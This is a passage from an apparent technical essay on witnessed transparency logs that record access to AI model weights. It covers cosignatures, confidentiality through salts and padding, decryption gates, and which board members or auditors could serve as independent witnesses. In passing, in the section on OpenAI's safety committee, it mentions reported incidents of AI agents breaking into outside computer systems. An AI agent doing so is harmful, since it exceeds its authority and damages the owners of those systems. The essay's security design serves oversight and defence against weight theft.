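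2. **Validity.** Cloudflare later fetches the changes behind the epoch, rebuilds the affected parts of the tree and confirms that WhatsApp only added to it. This takes much more computing, so a separate machine does it in its own time.

The uniqueness signature alone is weaker than a cosignature under the C2SP protocol, where the witness verifies a consistency proof before it signs. WhatsApp could obtain a uniqueness signature on an epoch that deleted old entries, and Cloudflare would discover the deletion only at the second check. *Auditing Key Transparency*, a talk by Cloudflare and WhatsApp engineers Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, describes separate keys for the two kinds of signature, so that nobody confuses them. A weight-access log has no reason to split the work this way, because its consistency proofs are small enough for a witness to finish the whole check before it signs.

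Cloudflare deletes its uniqueness record for each epoch after a month. It also requires epoch numbers to keep rising, which should still prevent WhatsApp from reusing an old one. But a witness for a weight-access log should keep its records permanently, since a dispute may begin years after an incident.

WhatsApp aims to publish an epoch every 30 seconds, which Galicer and colleagues found hard to sustain. During at least one incident, epochs stopped and Cloudflare had nothing to sign. Key changes piled up in the meantime, so the proofs for the delayed epochs grew to six times their usual size. Cloudflare didn't have enough computing capacity for proofs that large, and verification slowed down. Timestamps also caused difficulty, because Cloudflare can't easily reproduce an old signature that includes the time.

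The backlog problem comes from WhatsApp's proofs having to cover every changed part of a very large directory. A weight-access log wouldn't have this problem, because even after a month without contact with its witnesses, its first consistency proof would be less than 2 KB at any realistic log size. The developer would therefore have no technical excuse for starting a new log after an outage.

If WhatsApp's log is corrupted, the company's plan is for engineers to restore a backup, or start again from the last good state or from nothing, then register a new log name with Cloudflare and release a new version of the app. Cloudflare's service also lets a log's operator mark its own log as disabled, according to the service's documentation, *Key Transparency Auditor*. Restarting is tolerable for directories of current keys, since phones can register their keys again, but nobody can recreate last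 year's accesses to model weights. An AI developer with the same power could close a log that had become embarrassing and open an empty one, so outside witnesses should have to approve any restart, and the new log's first entry should contain the old log's last cosigned tree head.

Cloudflare publishes its results, and anyone can repeat its checks with a free program, so Cloudflare is easier to catch if it signs something wrong. It is less clear how much its signatures protect ordinary WhatsApp users. Cloudflare says a log can pass the signatures on to its users, but that leaves open whether WhatsApp's app rejects a history without them. If it doesn't, a split view could succeed on a phone even though Cloudflare signed only one version.

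### One auditor for two services

The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* points out that Cloudflare now audits the two largest encrypted messaging services. It adds that Signal's second outside auditor resolves the concern about relying on Cloudflare, because the design still works if Cloudflare is dishonest. This is true of Signal, since an attacker who controlled its server and stole Cloudflare's key would still need Trail of Bits to sign. But Cloudflare is WhatsApp's only outside auditor, so the same theft there would leave it with none.

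One honest outside auditor can prevent a split view if every user's app requires its signature, so The Next Web goes too far in arguing that a single auditor would bring back the trust problem the design exists to remove. But with only one auditor, a stolen key, a court order or a private agreement is enough to allow a split view.

Cloudflare audits Signal and WhatsApp on the same infrastructure, so an outage of more than a week would set off warnings for Signal's users and interrupt the audit of WhatsApp. Its validity check also relies on an open-source library from Meta, WhatsApp's parent company. If that library had a flaw that let a deleted entry go unnoticed, WhatsApp's log and its auditor might share it. Trail of Bits' separate program reduces this risk for Signal.

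AI developers could end up in a similar position if they all hired the one firm that had already built the software. Sharing a witness is harmless as long as each log also requires cosignatures from organisations that the shared witness can't influence. But an intruder would have more reason to attack a witness if its key were useful against five developers instead of one.

### Shared witness networks

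Signal and WhatsApp each had to recruit auditors and give them software suited to their particular logs. Google's TrustFabric team, which builds software for transparency logs, has tried to create witnesses that any log can use. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes the team's first attempt, OmniWitness, which volunteers ran on their own machines. OmniWitness followed several logs, including ones for software written in Go, for Android and for firmware updates. The main difficulty was keeping the volunteers' software and lists of logs up to date.

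The team responded with the ArmoredWitness, a small dedicated device with open hardware and software designs. Custodians around the world host the devices, and a public log records every version of the firmware so that outsiders can check what the devices are supposed to run. According to Transparency.dev's undated post, there are 15 devices, and TrustFabric is the only organisation whose reputation stands behind them.

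A checker who counts organisations should therefore treat all 15 devices as one witness. The custodians make it harder for a thief or a local authority to seize the devices, but anyone who can push a firmware update to all of them could change what they sign. The firmware log would contain evidence of such an update, but a director might see it only after relying on a false tree head. An AI developer that gave identical witness boxes to ten board members would create the same weakness, and the developer would control the updates to the devices meant to check it.

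The Witness Network, a newer scheme, publishes shared lists of logs. A log operator applies once and participating witnesses add the log automatically, so the operator doesn't have to negotiate with each witness. This also lets organisations with different owners and machines serve the same log. Geomys reloads the lists every 15 minutes, and IPng Networks' two witnesses reload them every 3 and 17 minutes.

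Judging by their names, the smaller list allows for 4,000 logs and ten requests a second in total, and the larger for 40,000 logs and 100 requests a second. Either rate would allow each log to request a cosignature about every seven minutes. IPng Networks has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. A weight-access log that needed a cosignature every ten minutes would add little load to any of these machines.

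Reliability is a bigger obstacle than capacity. "Staging" means a rehearsal before full service, and most of the network is still at that stage:

- **Google.** Transparency.dev listed development and staging witnesses in April 2026 and was still preparing a production one. Staff monitor the staging witnesses, but a failure doesn't page anyone. Log operators who want guaranteed service can ask the team about it.
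- **IPng Networks.** In November 2026, its production witness was under construction with no launch date. It promises to support the other two until the end of 2029, on a best-effort basis.
- **Geomys.** It expects bugs in its staging witness, which runs the latest development code. Geomys plans to keep it going for the foreseeable future, again without pagers.

Production witnesses exist outside this group, including those of the three related companies on Sigsum's first production policy. Certificate logs may soon increase demand for witnesses, since Transparency.dev's *Releases* for TesseraCT, Google's certificate-log software, include an option to publish tree heads that the Witness Network has cosigned. But a developer that wants reliable cosignatures today would need agreements with particular organisations. The free network can supplement those organisations' witnesses, provided that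 the log can keep running when a volunteer's machine goes offline.

### Is Sigstore's new log witnessed?

Sigstore is a free service that lets programmers sign software and records the signatures in a public log called Rekor. Its developers designed a second version, Rekor v2, partly to build in witnessing. Sigstore listed witnessing as still to come in *Rekor v2*, which announced the first test release, and promised it soon in *Rekor v2 GA*, when the new version became generally available in October 2025.

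Rekor v2, Sigstore's log software, supports witnessing. Sigstore's *Releases* lists "Enable log witnessing" among the changes in version 2.0.1, dated 10 November 2025. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, a guide to how the chip maker signs its own software, describes witnessing as part of the design. Neither source establishes that Sigstore's public log carries cosignatures today, or that any program rejects a tree head without them.

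Most users won't benefit yet. In July 2026, Sigstore announced that Rekor v1 would stay the default for the foreseeable future. Rekor v2 runs in production, but projects have to opt in. Changing the default would break older signing programs, and the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures will break them again, so Sigstore wants to disrupt its users as few times as possible.

The delay that witnesses add was a minor problem for Sigstore compared with changing software that thousands of projects depend on. Rekor v2 already groups requests and publishes a tree head about every two seconds, and Sigstore expected cosignatures to add a few seconds more. A weight-access log should require cosignatures from its first day, when it has perhaps ten checkers to equip and no old software to accommodate. Converting even ten checkers later would be awkward if management had to approve the change.

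### What does not carry over

On Signal and WhatsApp, Alice's phone creates her key, so her app can automatically check her log entry and detect a false one. In a weight-access log, only engineer B can check the entry for B's copy of the weights in this way, so the log depends on its monitors, who mostly work for the developer.

Employees could take on part of Alice's role. Once a week, software could send each employee a list of the accesses logged under their name, and each approver a list of their logged approvals. An engineer might spot a read that someone else made with a stolen password, and an executive might spot an approval they never gave. Each list should come with inclusion proofs against a cosigned tree head, so that the employee and the board see the same entries. These checks wouldn't catch an employee who copied the weights, because that employee has every reason to stay silent.

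Messaging users are also safer because there are so many of them. Signal doesn't require users to identify themselves when they look up a key, so its server would struggle to show a false version of the log to one person and the true version to everyone else. With millions of phones checking on their own schedules, an attacker is likely to eventually send someone a version meant for someone else. A weight-access log has only a few named readers, so cosignatures have to make up for the missing protection.

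Signal and WhatsApp write the software that checks their own logs, a weakness that an AI developer's checkers can avoid. A new version of either app could drop the check or accept a different auditor's key, and most phones would install it overnight. Ten checkers can get their software from an audit firm or compile it from public code. They can also compare its settings by telephone once a quarter, which would be impractical for WhatsApp's users.

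Small scale makes the outside party's job easier too. Galicer and colleagues attribute the shortage of key-log auditors to a lack of expertise, the number of incompatible designs and the cost of auditing at WhatsApp's size. A weight-access log costs almost nothing to audit and can avoid the incompatibility by using the C2SP format. Expertise and willing organisations remain scarce. Transparency.dev's *And that's a wrap!* (2025) quotes Valsorda telling other builders of such systems that "the hard part is the part that you can't build alone".

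### AI developers have yet to follow

No AI developer appears to have announced a weight-access log with outside witnesses. A developer could be running one privately, but then no outsiders except the board or regulator relying on it would know about it or be able to learn from its design.

The nearest proposal is Hard Witness, a prototype that records what happens on servers running AI models and has several witnesses sign the record. An evaluator at a safety institute or regulator can verify the record offline on a laptop. Its makers propose a trial in which three of five witnesses must sign and the institute holds at least one of the keys. Before finishing the protocol, they checked it with automated proof tools and found two real errors. They were still looking for a first named deployment.

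Hard Witness claims that a company that installs it can no longer falsify its audit trail. Witnesses can't guarantee that much, because the recording program runs on the company's servers, where the company could still invent or omit events. A weight-access log built the same way would also need to hide its entries from the witnesses, who might include foreign governments.

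## Keeping the log confidential while outsiders witness it

A developer can hide every entry from its witnesses and still get cosignatures. To check that a log has only grown, a witness needs the log's size, its root hash and a consistency proof, none of which identifies a person or a model. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard, bases its design on this. In this design, the company that produces the records also runs the log and stores the entries, as an AI developer would, and only signed tree heads leave the company.

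Each entry in Mih's design is normally the hash of a record that the company keeps in separate storage. The company can delete a record without changing the log, for example to comply with privacy law. But it could also delete a record to destroy evidence, and the remaining hash would show only that the record had existed. Someone outside the company's control therefore needs a copy of the records.

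Under the draft, a company that chooses to publish its tree heads must declare the longest interval between them, so that a missing tree head is a warning. It must also name its witnesses, and a witness that the company runs itself doesn't count. It must not describe entries added since the last cosigned tree head as witnessed.

In return, Mih claims, outsiders can establish the latest time by which an entry existed and confirm that nobody has reordered, removed or rewritten entries. These claims hold against a dishonest company only if the witnesses are independent and wouldn't jointly conceal a conflict. They also depend on overlapping quorums, which the draft doesn't require.

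### Guessing what a hash hides

Mih says that a tree head reveals only the log's size and timing, but this is true only if nobody can guess the records behind the hashes. Mih's records normally carry signatures, which make them hard to guess, but a plain access record can be guessed.

A consistency proof can contain the hash of a single entry. When the toy log grows from seven entries to eight, the proof consists of 40, 72, 55 and 19, and 72 is the hash of the AI agent's access at 16:30. A witness that knew the record format could hash every plausible record until one matched. With 500 people and programs, four actions, 20 versions of the weights and 3,600 seconds in the hour, there are 144 million possible records. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second could try them all in about 15 seconds.

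The standard remedy is a *salt*, a random value that the developer hashes together with the record. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics* explains it with a person's age. An attacker can hash every age from 18 to 100 and look for a match, but can't try every possible value of an unknown 128-bit salt. Anyone who later receives the record and its salt can still verify the hash.

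A salt takes only 16 bytes, but the developer must keep it as long as the record. Without the salt, nobody can prove what the entry contained, so a developer that wanted to hide an entry could claim to have lost the salt. Whoever holds outside copies of the records should hold the salts too.

A *keyed hash* uses one secret key for many records instead of a fresh salt for each. *Proteus* (2026), a framework for device logs, replaces personal details with keyed hashes so that equal values still match. An analyst could then see that one unnamed person had opened the weights 40 times in a night. But an analyst who knew the staff rota might work out the name, and anyone who stole the key could test guesses against every record. Random salts are therefore safer for the hashes in the tree, while keyed hashes are more useful inside the records, for readers who need to spot patterns without knowing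 names.

### An hourly tree head

Salts don't hide how often people and software use the weights. If the developer requests a cosignature after every access, each witness learns when every access happened. A rival lab might infer from these times when a training run ended, and a burst of accesses at three in the morning might suggest a security incident.

In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) faced a similar problem when they designed a public ledger for secret US surveillance orders. In an area with little crime, a criminal organisation could be warned just by seeing that a local judge had posted something. They suggested that a higher court post on the judge's behalf, or that judges sign anonymously as members of a group. An AI developer with its own log has no other signers to hide among, but it can sign at fixed times and add dummy entries.

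Suppose the developer signs the toy log every hour. The last column shows the effect of padding the log so that it always grows by four entries an hour.

| Tree head | Accesses in the past hour | Size without padding | Size with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 10:00 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 11:00 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 12:00 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 13:00 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 14:00 | 1 | 6 | 24 |
| 15:00 | 0 | 6 | 28 |
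| 16:00 | 1 | 7 | 32 |
| 17:00 | 1 | 8 | 36 |

Padding the log with dummy entries makes every hour look the same to a witness. Each dummy entry is a salted hash of the word "padding", which a witness can't distinguish from the hash of a real access. Without padding, a witness couldn't tell the minute of an access, but could still see that nobody accessed the weights between, say, noon and one o'clock.

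If a fifth access occurred within an hour, the developer would have to hold it back until the next hour, which weakens the evidence, or let the log grow by eight and reveal a busy hour. The developer should therefore set the hourly number of entries well above what it expects in its busiest hour. At 1,000 entries an hour, the log gains 8.76 million entries a year, or about 4.4 GB if each record and its salt take up 500 bytes. Mih allows padding but doesn't define a scheme for it.

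The fixed interval has a more serious drawback. According to Mih, a company can backdate an entry by up to the declared interval plus the time witnesses take to respond. With hourly tree heads, management would have 40 minutes after engineer B's copy at 11:20 to decide what to record about it in the log. A ten-minute interval would shorten this window, but the developer would have to request six times as many cosignatures.

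Padding also lets a dishonest developer hide real entries. The developer could write several contradictory approvals for the same copy, log them all as padding, and months later reveal whichever one suited it, with a genuine cosigned date. To prevent this, someone must open each dummy entry soon after the developer logs it and confirm that it contains only padding.

### Who reads the entries

A monitor has to do that job, because witnesses never receive the entries and so can't even look up a record. If nobody else read the entries, the record of an unapproved copy could stay in the log for years without anyone objecting, even if the witnesses worked correctly.

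A monitor for a confidential log needs clearance to see every record and salt. Each hour, its software should hash the new records, rebuild the root and check that it matches the cosigned root. The monitor can then open the padding entries and compare the remaining entries with the list of approvals.

Fixed signing times also help against a developer that keeps the monitor on an old tree head while showing the board a newer one. Sigsum (2021) noted that this attack leaves no misconduct to prove afterwards, but a monitor that hasn't received the 15:00 tree head by 15:10 can raise an alarm without knowing what anyone else has seen.

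Cutter and Hurst, in *Global Consistency for AKD*, propose a similar division of labour for the key directory that WhatsApp uses. Witnesses would cosign a small log of only the directory's successive root hashes, while separate "heavy lift" verifiers examined the changes behind them. A weight-access log is small enough for one monitor to read in full, so the difficulty is clearance, not computing power. The security team has clearance but works for the developer, so the log also needs at least one monitor that does not report to management.

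Employees don't need wider clearance to check the accesses logged under their own names. *VAMS* (2018), a system for auditing access to confidential data, files each request under an encrypted identifier based on the parties involved and a running number. Users calculate these identifiers in order, starting from one, until they find no more requests, while auditors go through the whole log. Engineers could look up their own accesses in the same way.

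### Showing one entry and hiding the rest

Suppose a court orders the developer to produce its record of the 11:20 copy, which is entry 5. The developer supplies the record, its salt, the cosigned tree head and the inclusion proof, and the other seven entries stay hidden. The first hash in the proof, 09, is the hash of entry 6, which records the 13:45 read. If the entries were not salted, the court could hash its guesses about that read and compare them with 09.

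The developer can also disclose part of a record. It salts and hashes the time, the person, the action, the version of the weights and the approval separately, then combines the five hashes into one entry. To show that an approved copy took place at 11:20, it reveals four fields and withholds engineer B's name. The IETF standard *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, describes a method of this kind for signed data such as digital identity documents. It also covers decoy hashes, which work like padding. The five salts and five hashes add about 240 bytes to each entry.

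A regulator who asks whether anyone else copied the weights that day needs a complete run of entries, because a single entry can't show that there were no others. Mih's design lets a checker verify that the run is complete. If the fields are salted separately, the developer could reveal the action in each of that day's entries and keep the other fields hidden. The regulator would learn how many copies there were, but not who made them.

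Frankle and colleagues went further by using *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Their software can prove that a hidden judge's order and a hidden police request name the same email address. A developer could prove in the same way that a hidden access record and a hidden approval name the same version of the weights. The proof is 287 bytes and takes a few milliseconds to check. In another version, the access record can match any one of up to 1,000 approvals, and checking the proof takes about a third of a second.

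These proofs are harder to set up than salts. Anyone who knows the random numbers behind the system's keys can prove false statements, so several independent parties have to generate the keys together. Each proof also reveals the length of the hidden text unless the developer pads all records to one length. A weight-access log with a cleared monitor probably doesn't need these proofs. They make more sense if a foreign regulator needs assurance about approvals but can't get clearance.

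### Accesses that nobody logs

A company that follows Mih's draft perfectly can still omit a record or keep a second log. Mih acknowledges this in the draft and adds that witnesses give no evidence that the records are true.

Frankle and colleagues faced the same problem with surveillance orders. They cite a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 on suspicion of forging judges' signatures to spy on a love interest for about a year. In their system, the judge posts a salted hash of each order to the ledger, and the police post a hash of the request they send to a technology company. Before the company hands over any data, it checks the judge's signature and confirms that the request matches a hash on the ledger, so a forged or unlogged request should fail.

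The company could still ignore the rule. Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone can't make a log match real events, and they rely partly on police and companies being able to report each other. If the two collude and post nothing, the last safeguard is a judge who asks for the ledger records when the data is presented as evidence. A theft of weights may never reach court, so a weight-access log needs a stronger check at the moment of access.

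### Making the log a condition of decryption

Because nobody can tell whether the holder of a key has used it, Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, puts the decryption key inside a hardware device that never releases it. The device stores the log's last root hash and decrypts a file only after verifying an inclusion proof for the request and a consistency proof from the stored root.

Ryan recognised that a split view would defeat this design. The operator could show the device a history that includes the request and show everyone else one that doesn't. The device can't reliably take part in gossip, so Ryan has it sign its current root together with a value nobody could have predicted, such as the date and that day's closing figure from a stock exchange. Users compare the signed root with their own view of the log. If the operator denies them access to the device or the log, they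 should assume it is decrypting in secret.

Cosignatures can expose the fork before the device decrypts anything. For model weights, the developer would encrypt the files with an ordinary key and put that key under the control of a *decryption gate*:

1. The engineer's software logs a request that names the person, the version of the weights, the machine and the approval.
2. The log signs a new tree head and collects cosignatures.
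3. The software sends the gate the request, both proofs and the cosigned tree head.
4. The gate checks the proofs and counts the cosignatures under the same rule that the directors use.
5. The gate releases the key to the named machine, which erases it after use.

With a sufficient quorum, the request must be in the same history that directors and monitors see. The gate must also record which requests it has already accepted. Ryan's device would accept the same logged request twice, so an engineer could log a request to load the weights on Monday and reuse it on Tuesday without creating a new log entry.

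*Keypad*, a file system for easily stolen devices such as laptops, works on the same principle. It logs each file operation on a remote server, downloads the file's key and erases it shortly afterwards. A thief who can read the disk still can't decrypt a file without leaving a record on the server.

A single gate would be an obvious target for attackers. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) describes a version that splits the decryption key among several trustees so that, for example, any three of five can decrypt together. Each trustee stores one root hash and checks both proofs before using its share. Trustees could be automatic services run by charities and foundations, or dedicated security chips. Since a trustee already does most of a witness's work, one organisation could do both jobs.

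Cheval and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols, to prove the design's central property. If someone else learns an encrypted secret, whoever encrypted it will find the decryption request in the log, provided they can read and verify the log. The proof assumes that the trustees follow the rules and that whoever encrypted the secret is honest. The second assumption is natural when people are protecting their own data, but an AI developer encrypts its own weights, and nothing in the protocol stops it from keeping an unencrypted copy.

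### Delay and availability

A gate would add a few seconds each time the weights are loaded. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the first part of that delay in a prototype log for AI policy decisions. With four parallel requests, the median wait rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds when the software confirmed that each record was on disk before replying. Throughput fell from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240, which would still be plenty for a weight-access log.

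Getting witness cosignatures takes longer. Blauzvern told Dahlberg that Sigstore wanted to stay well below ten seconds, because existing programs were probably not set to wait that long. A ten-second delay would matter less for model weights. Reading a terabyte from storage at 10 GB a second already takes 100 seconds, and an inference server needs the gate only when it loads the weights, not each time it answers a user.

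The gate doesn't fit well with hourly tree heads, though, because an engineer could wait an hour for permission. The developer could sign a padded tree head every ten seconds instead. That is about 40 times as often as the shared witness lists allow for each log, so the developer would need witnesses that had agreed to the extra load.

Availability is a bigger problem. A missing quorum only delays the directors' next tree head if there is no gate, but a gate would also prevent a crashed server from reloading the weights. Servers that already hold them could keep running. Directors could tolerate the 18 hours a year without a quorum under a 6-of-7 rule, but with a gate, no server could load the weights during those hours. Witnesses would also gain power over the developer's business, since two of them could stop a launch under the same rule by refusing to sign.

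The developer would probably insist on an emergency key. If management held it alone, anyone in management could bypass the log by declaring an emergency. It would be safer to split the key between the company and at least two outsiders, such as an auditor and an independent director. After each use, the developer should log what happened and encrypt the weights under a new key.

### Copies the gate cannot cover

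The gate controls only encrypted copies whose keys it holds. A training cluster produces new weights unencrypted and may save them many times before the run ends. Old backups, copies at a cloud partner and files an engineer saved before the gate existed are also outside its control. The developer would have to find these copies and encrypt or delete them, and an outsider would have trouble confirming that the developer had found them all.

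The machines that run the weights hold them unencrypted in memory. An administrator who can read that memory can copy the weights without going through the gate. The log would contain one accurate entry, showing that an inference server loaded the weights, but no record of the theft. Ryan's protocol likewise covers only whether a decryption took place. It relies on other controls to govern who may decrypt and what happens to the data afterwards.

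A gate is therefore most useful against theft from storage and when the developer has already reduced the number of copies. Once the weights are in use, the network and hardware controls that RAND recommends have to protect them. At the highest security levels, those controls include isolated networks, which make it harder to reach outside witnesses.

### Reaching witnesses from an isolated network

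A log server doesn't need an internet connection to get cosignatures. Mih lets tree heads travel to witnesses by any means, and C2SP's *tlog witness* protocol requires no authentication beyond the log's signature on the tree head. The server can send its requests through a data diode to an ordinary computer outside, which relays them to the witnesses. This relay could delay or drop a request, but it couldn't alter a tree head without invalidating the signature. Witnesses can also use relays, called bastions, to avoid exposing the machine with their signing key directly to the internet.

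The relay should save every request and deliver them to each witness in order. If a witness was offline at 14:00, the relay can send it the 14:00 request before the 15:00 one without involving the log server. Order matters even more under Mih's draft, because a witness must treat any tree head that doesn't directly follow the last one it accepted as evidence of tampering. If the relay skipped the requests a witness missed, the witness would treat an honest developer's log as tampered with.

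Any outgoing link could also carry stolen data. Hashes look random, so a filter can't always tell whether someone has hidden information in them. The main protection is therefore a strict limit on volume. A request with one ML-DSA-44 signature fits in 5 KB. Even if every byte carried stolen data, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take more than 20,000 years at one request an hour, or about 60 years at one every ten seconds. Neither limit would stop the theft of a 32-byte encryption key, so thieves must not be able to get the encrypted weights by another route.

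Directors and outside monitors can collect the cosigned tree heads from the relay, but a decryption gate inside the isolated network needs the cosignatures sent back, which requires a second one-way link pointing inwards. The receiving computer can reject anything that isn't exactly the right length or doesn't verify under a known witness's key. But the small program that makes these checks still has to process data from outside, and a flaw in it could let an attacker in.

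A developer that won't accept an inward link could let outside organisations install their witnesses inside the isolated network. The gate would then work without any outside connection, but the developer would physically control every witness the gate depended on.

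## Board members and auditors as witnesses

A witness that cosigns a log every ten minutes signs it more than 52,000 times a year. No board member or auditor would do that by hand, so software does all the checking. Choosing a witness therefore means choosing who controls the machine that runs the software and who is accountable if it signs two conflicting histories.

A candidate should pass five tests:

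1. Independence: nobody who might want to rewrite the log can give the witness's operator orders, dismiss it or cut off its income. For a weight-access log, this includes the developer's chief executive.
2. Sole control: only the operator can reach the signing key and the record of the last tree head. Someone who can restore an old record can do as much damage as someone who steals the key.
3. Reliability: the machine runs for years, and someone is on call to repair it.
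4. Freedom and duty to speak: if a check fails, the operator may tell every checker and must do so.
5. Something to lose: a false signature would cost the operator its licence, its reputation or a great deal of money.

Any competent hosting company could keep the witness server running. It is harder to ensure that the operator is independent and free to speak, because that depends on who appoints it, who pays it and what it has agreed to keep secret.

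### What OpenAI's directors knew

Directors are possible witnesses because their job is to oversee management. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, they owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and they may inspect its books and records for purposes reasonably related to their role. A director could use that right to demand the weight-access log, but management would choose which version to supply.

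Testimony about OpenAI suggests that a board may hear little about the company it oversees. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, sued it, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission, and several former insiders gave evidence in spring 2026. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that directors were routinely not told about major developments, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that another former director, Tasha McCauley, said the board had little confidence in the information it received.

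Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, complained that chief executive Sam Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In a split-view attack, a log operator similarly shows conflicting versions of the log to different checkers.

Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that an expert called by Musk's side, assuming the allegation was true, said a board could not accept such conduct.

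This evidence comes from one side of a lawsuit. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Still, Toner and McCauley, who were on the board when ChatGPT launched, both say that management hadn't told them about the launch. A cosigned log wouldn't have warned them about a product launch. It could help a board find out who copied the model weights, but only if the witnesses don't depend on the executives the board oversees.

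### One director with a witness

If the company's IT staff set up a director's witness, they could copy its key or restore an old record. Even well-meant arrangements can leave access open. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, give their side of the dispute. They write that Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but that IT failed to do so and she later opened a sensitive message by accident. A director's key could remain on an assistant's laptop in the same way.

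A private hosting firm would solve the technical problem, but the director would still be in a weak position. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, he returned within days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, left the board. A director may also own shares in the company or help to run it. Anthropic's chief executive and president both sit on its board. A director who discovers a fork can tell fellow directors, but telling a regulator without the board's permission could breach a duty of confidentiality.

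Adding more directors as witnesses barely helps. Their devices and legal advice often come from the same company, so checkers should count the whole board as one witness. When a director leaves, the successor should start with a new key, because nobody can prove that the old one was never copied.

### A committee with its own adviser

A committee of non-executive directors could hire a security firm to run the witness. The firm would hold the signing key and take instructions only from the committee. US law requires listed companies to pay for the advisers that their audit committees choose, which would make it harder for management to stop paying the firm.

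OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an obvious candidate for a witness. It has the final say on releasing new models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and its newest member, Paul Christiano, are the only two of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the for-profit company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of the company. The Foundation controls the company, but the two boards share nine directors, so the Foundation could hardly serve as a separate witness.

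Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. A committee that discussed a failed check only in private would not meet that standard. 凤凰网 noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Kolter may have discussed them at length inside OpenAI, but a regulator can't rely on private discussions. The committee should therefore instruct its adviser in advance to send any conflict straight to every checker, so that directors never have to decide whether to disclose it.

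The committee would also need frank answers from engineers to find out why a check failed. Korbak and colleagues told the committee that their dismissals had made former coworkers afraid to speak. This is only one account of the dispute, but a committee that learns everything through management would struggle to tell a software fault from a cover-up.

### A separate trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from management. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent group of five people with no financial stake in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the Trust to elect one of five directors at first and a majority later. In 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the seven-member board. Existing trustees choose new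 ones in consultation with the company, so executives have some influence over who joins.

The Trust's power has limits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned stock market listing, describes a share held by the co-founders' company that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised a similar concern about stockholders before the details were public.

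This weakness may be tolerable in a witness, because founders who wanted to overrule the Trust would need other people's support, and checkers who heard about the attempt could stop counting the Trust's cosignature. Checkers would get no such warning if an executive privately pressured a contractor.

The trustees' expertise is in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, so they would still have to hire a technical operator to run the machine. Anthropic would probably pay for this, so the trustees should keep several years' budget in an account the company doesn't control.

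### Internal auditors

Internal auditors examine a company's controls and report directly to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three ways to staff the job:

| Model | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Sensitive data stays inside the company | Outsiders may see the company as marking its own homework |
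| Outside firm | Looks more independent and can start quickly | More sensitive data has to leave the company |
| Employees and outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with outside expertise | Harder to coordinate |

They conclude that a chief audit executive inside the company who can call on outside specialists offers the most flexibility.

A witness sees only sizes and hashes, so the developer gives up very little by sending them to an outside firm. Running the witness inside the developer's secure systems is a drawback, because the developer's administrators could reach the witness's signing key. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of letting outsiders evaluate models, including model theft, accidental exposure and access that persists after the work ends. A witness has no access to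 the model, so the most important of these risks for a witness is credential theft, in this case the theft of its signing key.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that internal audit alone is too close to the company to provide credible assurance. But internal auditors could make good monitors, since they can get clearance to read every entry and don't report to the managers who run the log. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors need technical access to verify that logging is complete. With that access, an internal auditor could make an authorised test copy of some weights and check that an entry for it appears under a cosigned tree head.

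Annual audits are the professional baseline for high-risk areas, but an omission could go unnoticed for most of a year between them. Continuous automated checks would suit an access log better, though Gomez and colleagues warn that somebody then has to audit the checking software. Auditors who recently helped build the log should wait before reviewing it.

### The financial auditor

The firm that audits a listed company's accounts has a lot to lose, because it depends on its licence, a regulator inspects its work, and investors can sue it. It also deals regularly with the board's audit committee and has enough staff to look after a machine around the clock.

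Most of these sanctions apply to the auditor's opinion on the accounts, though, and a forked access log wouldn't necessarily make the accounts wrong. Audit firms commonly limit their liability for other work by contract. US auditors must escalate signs of certain illegal acts, eventually to the securities regulator if the board fails to respond, but a forked log may not count as a sign of such an act.

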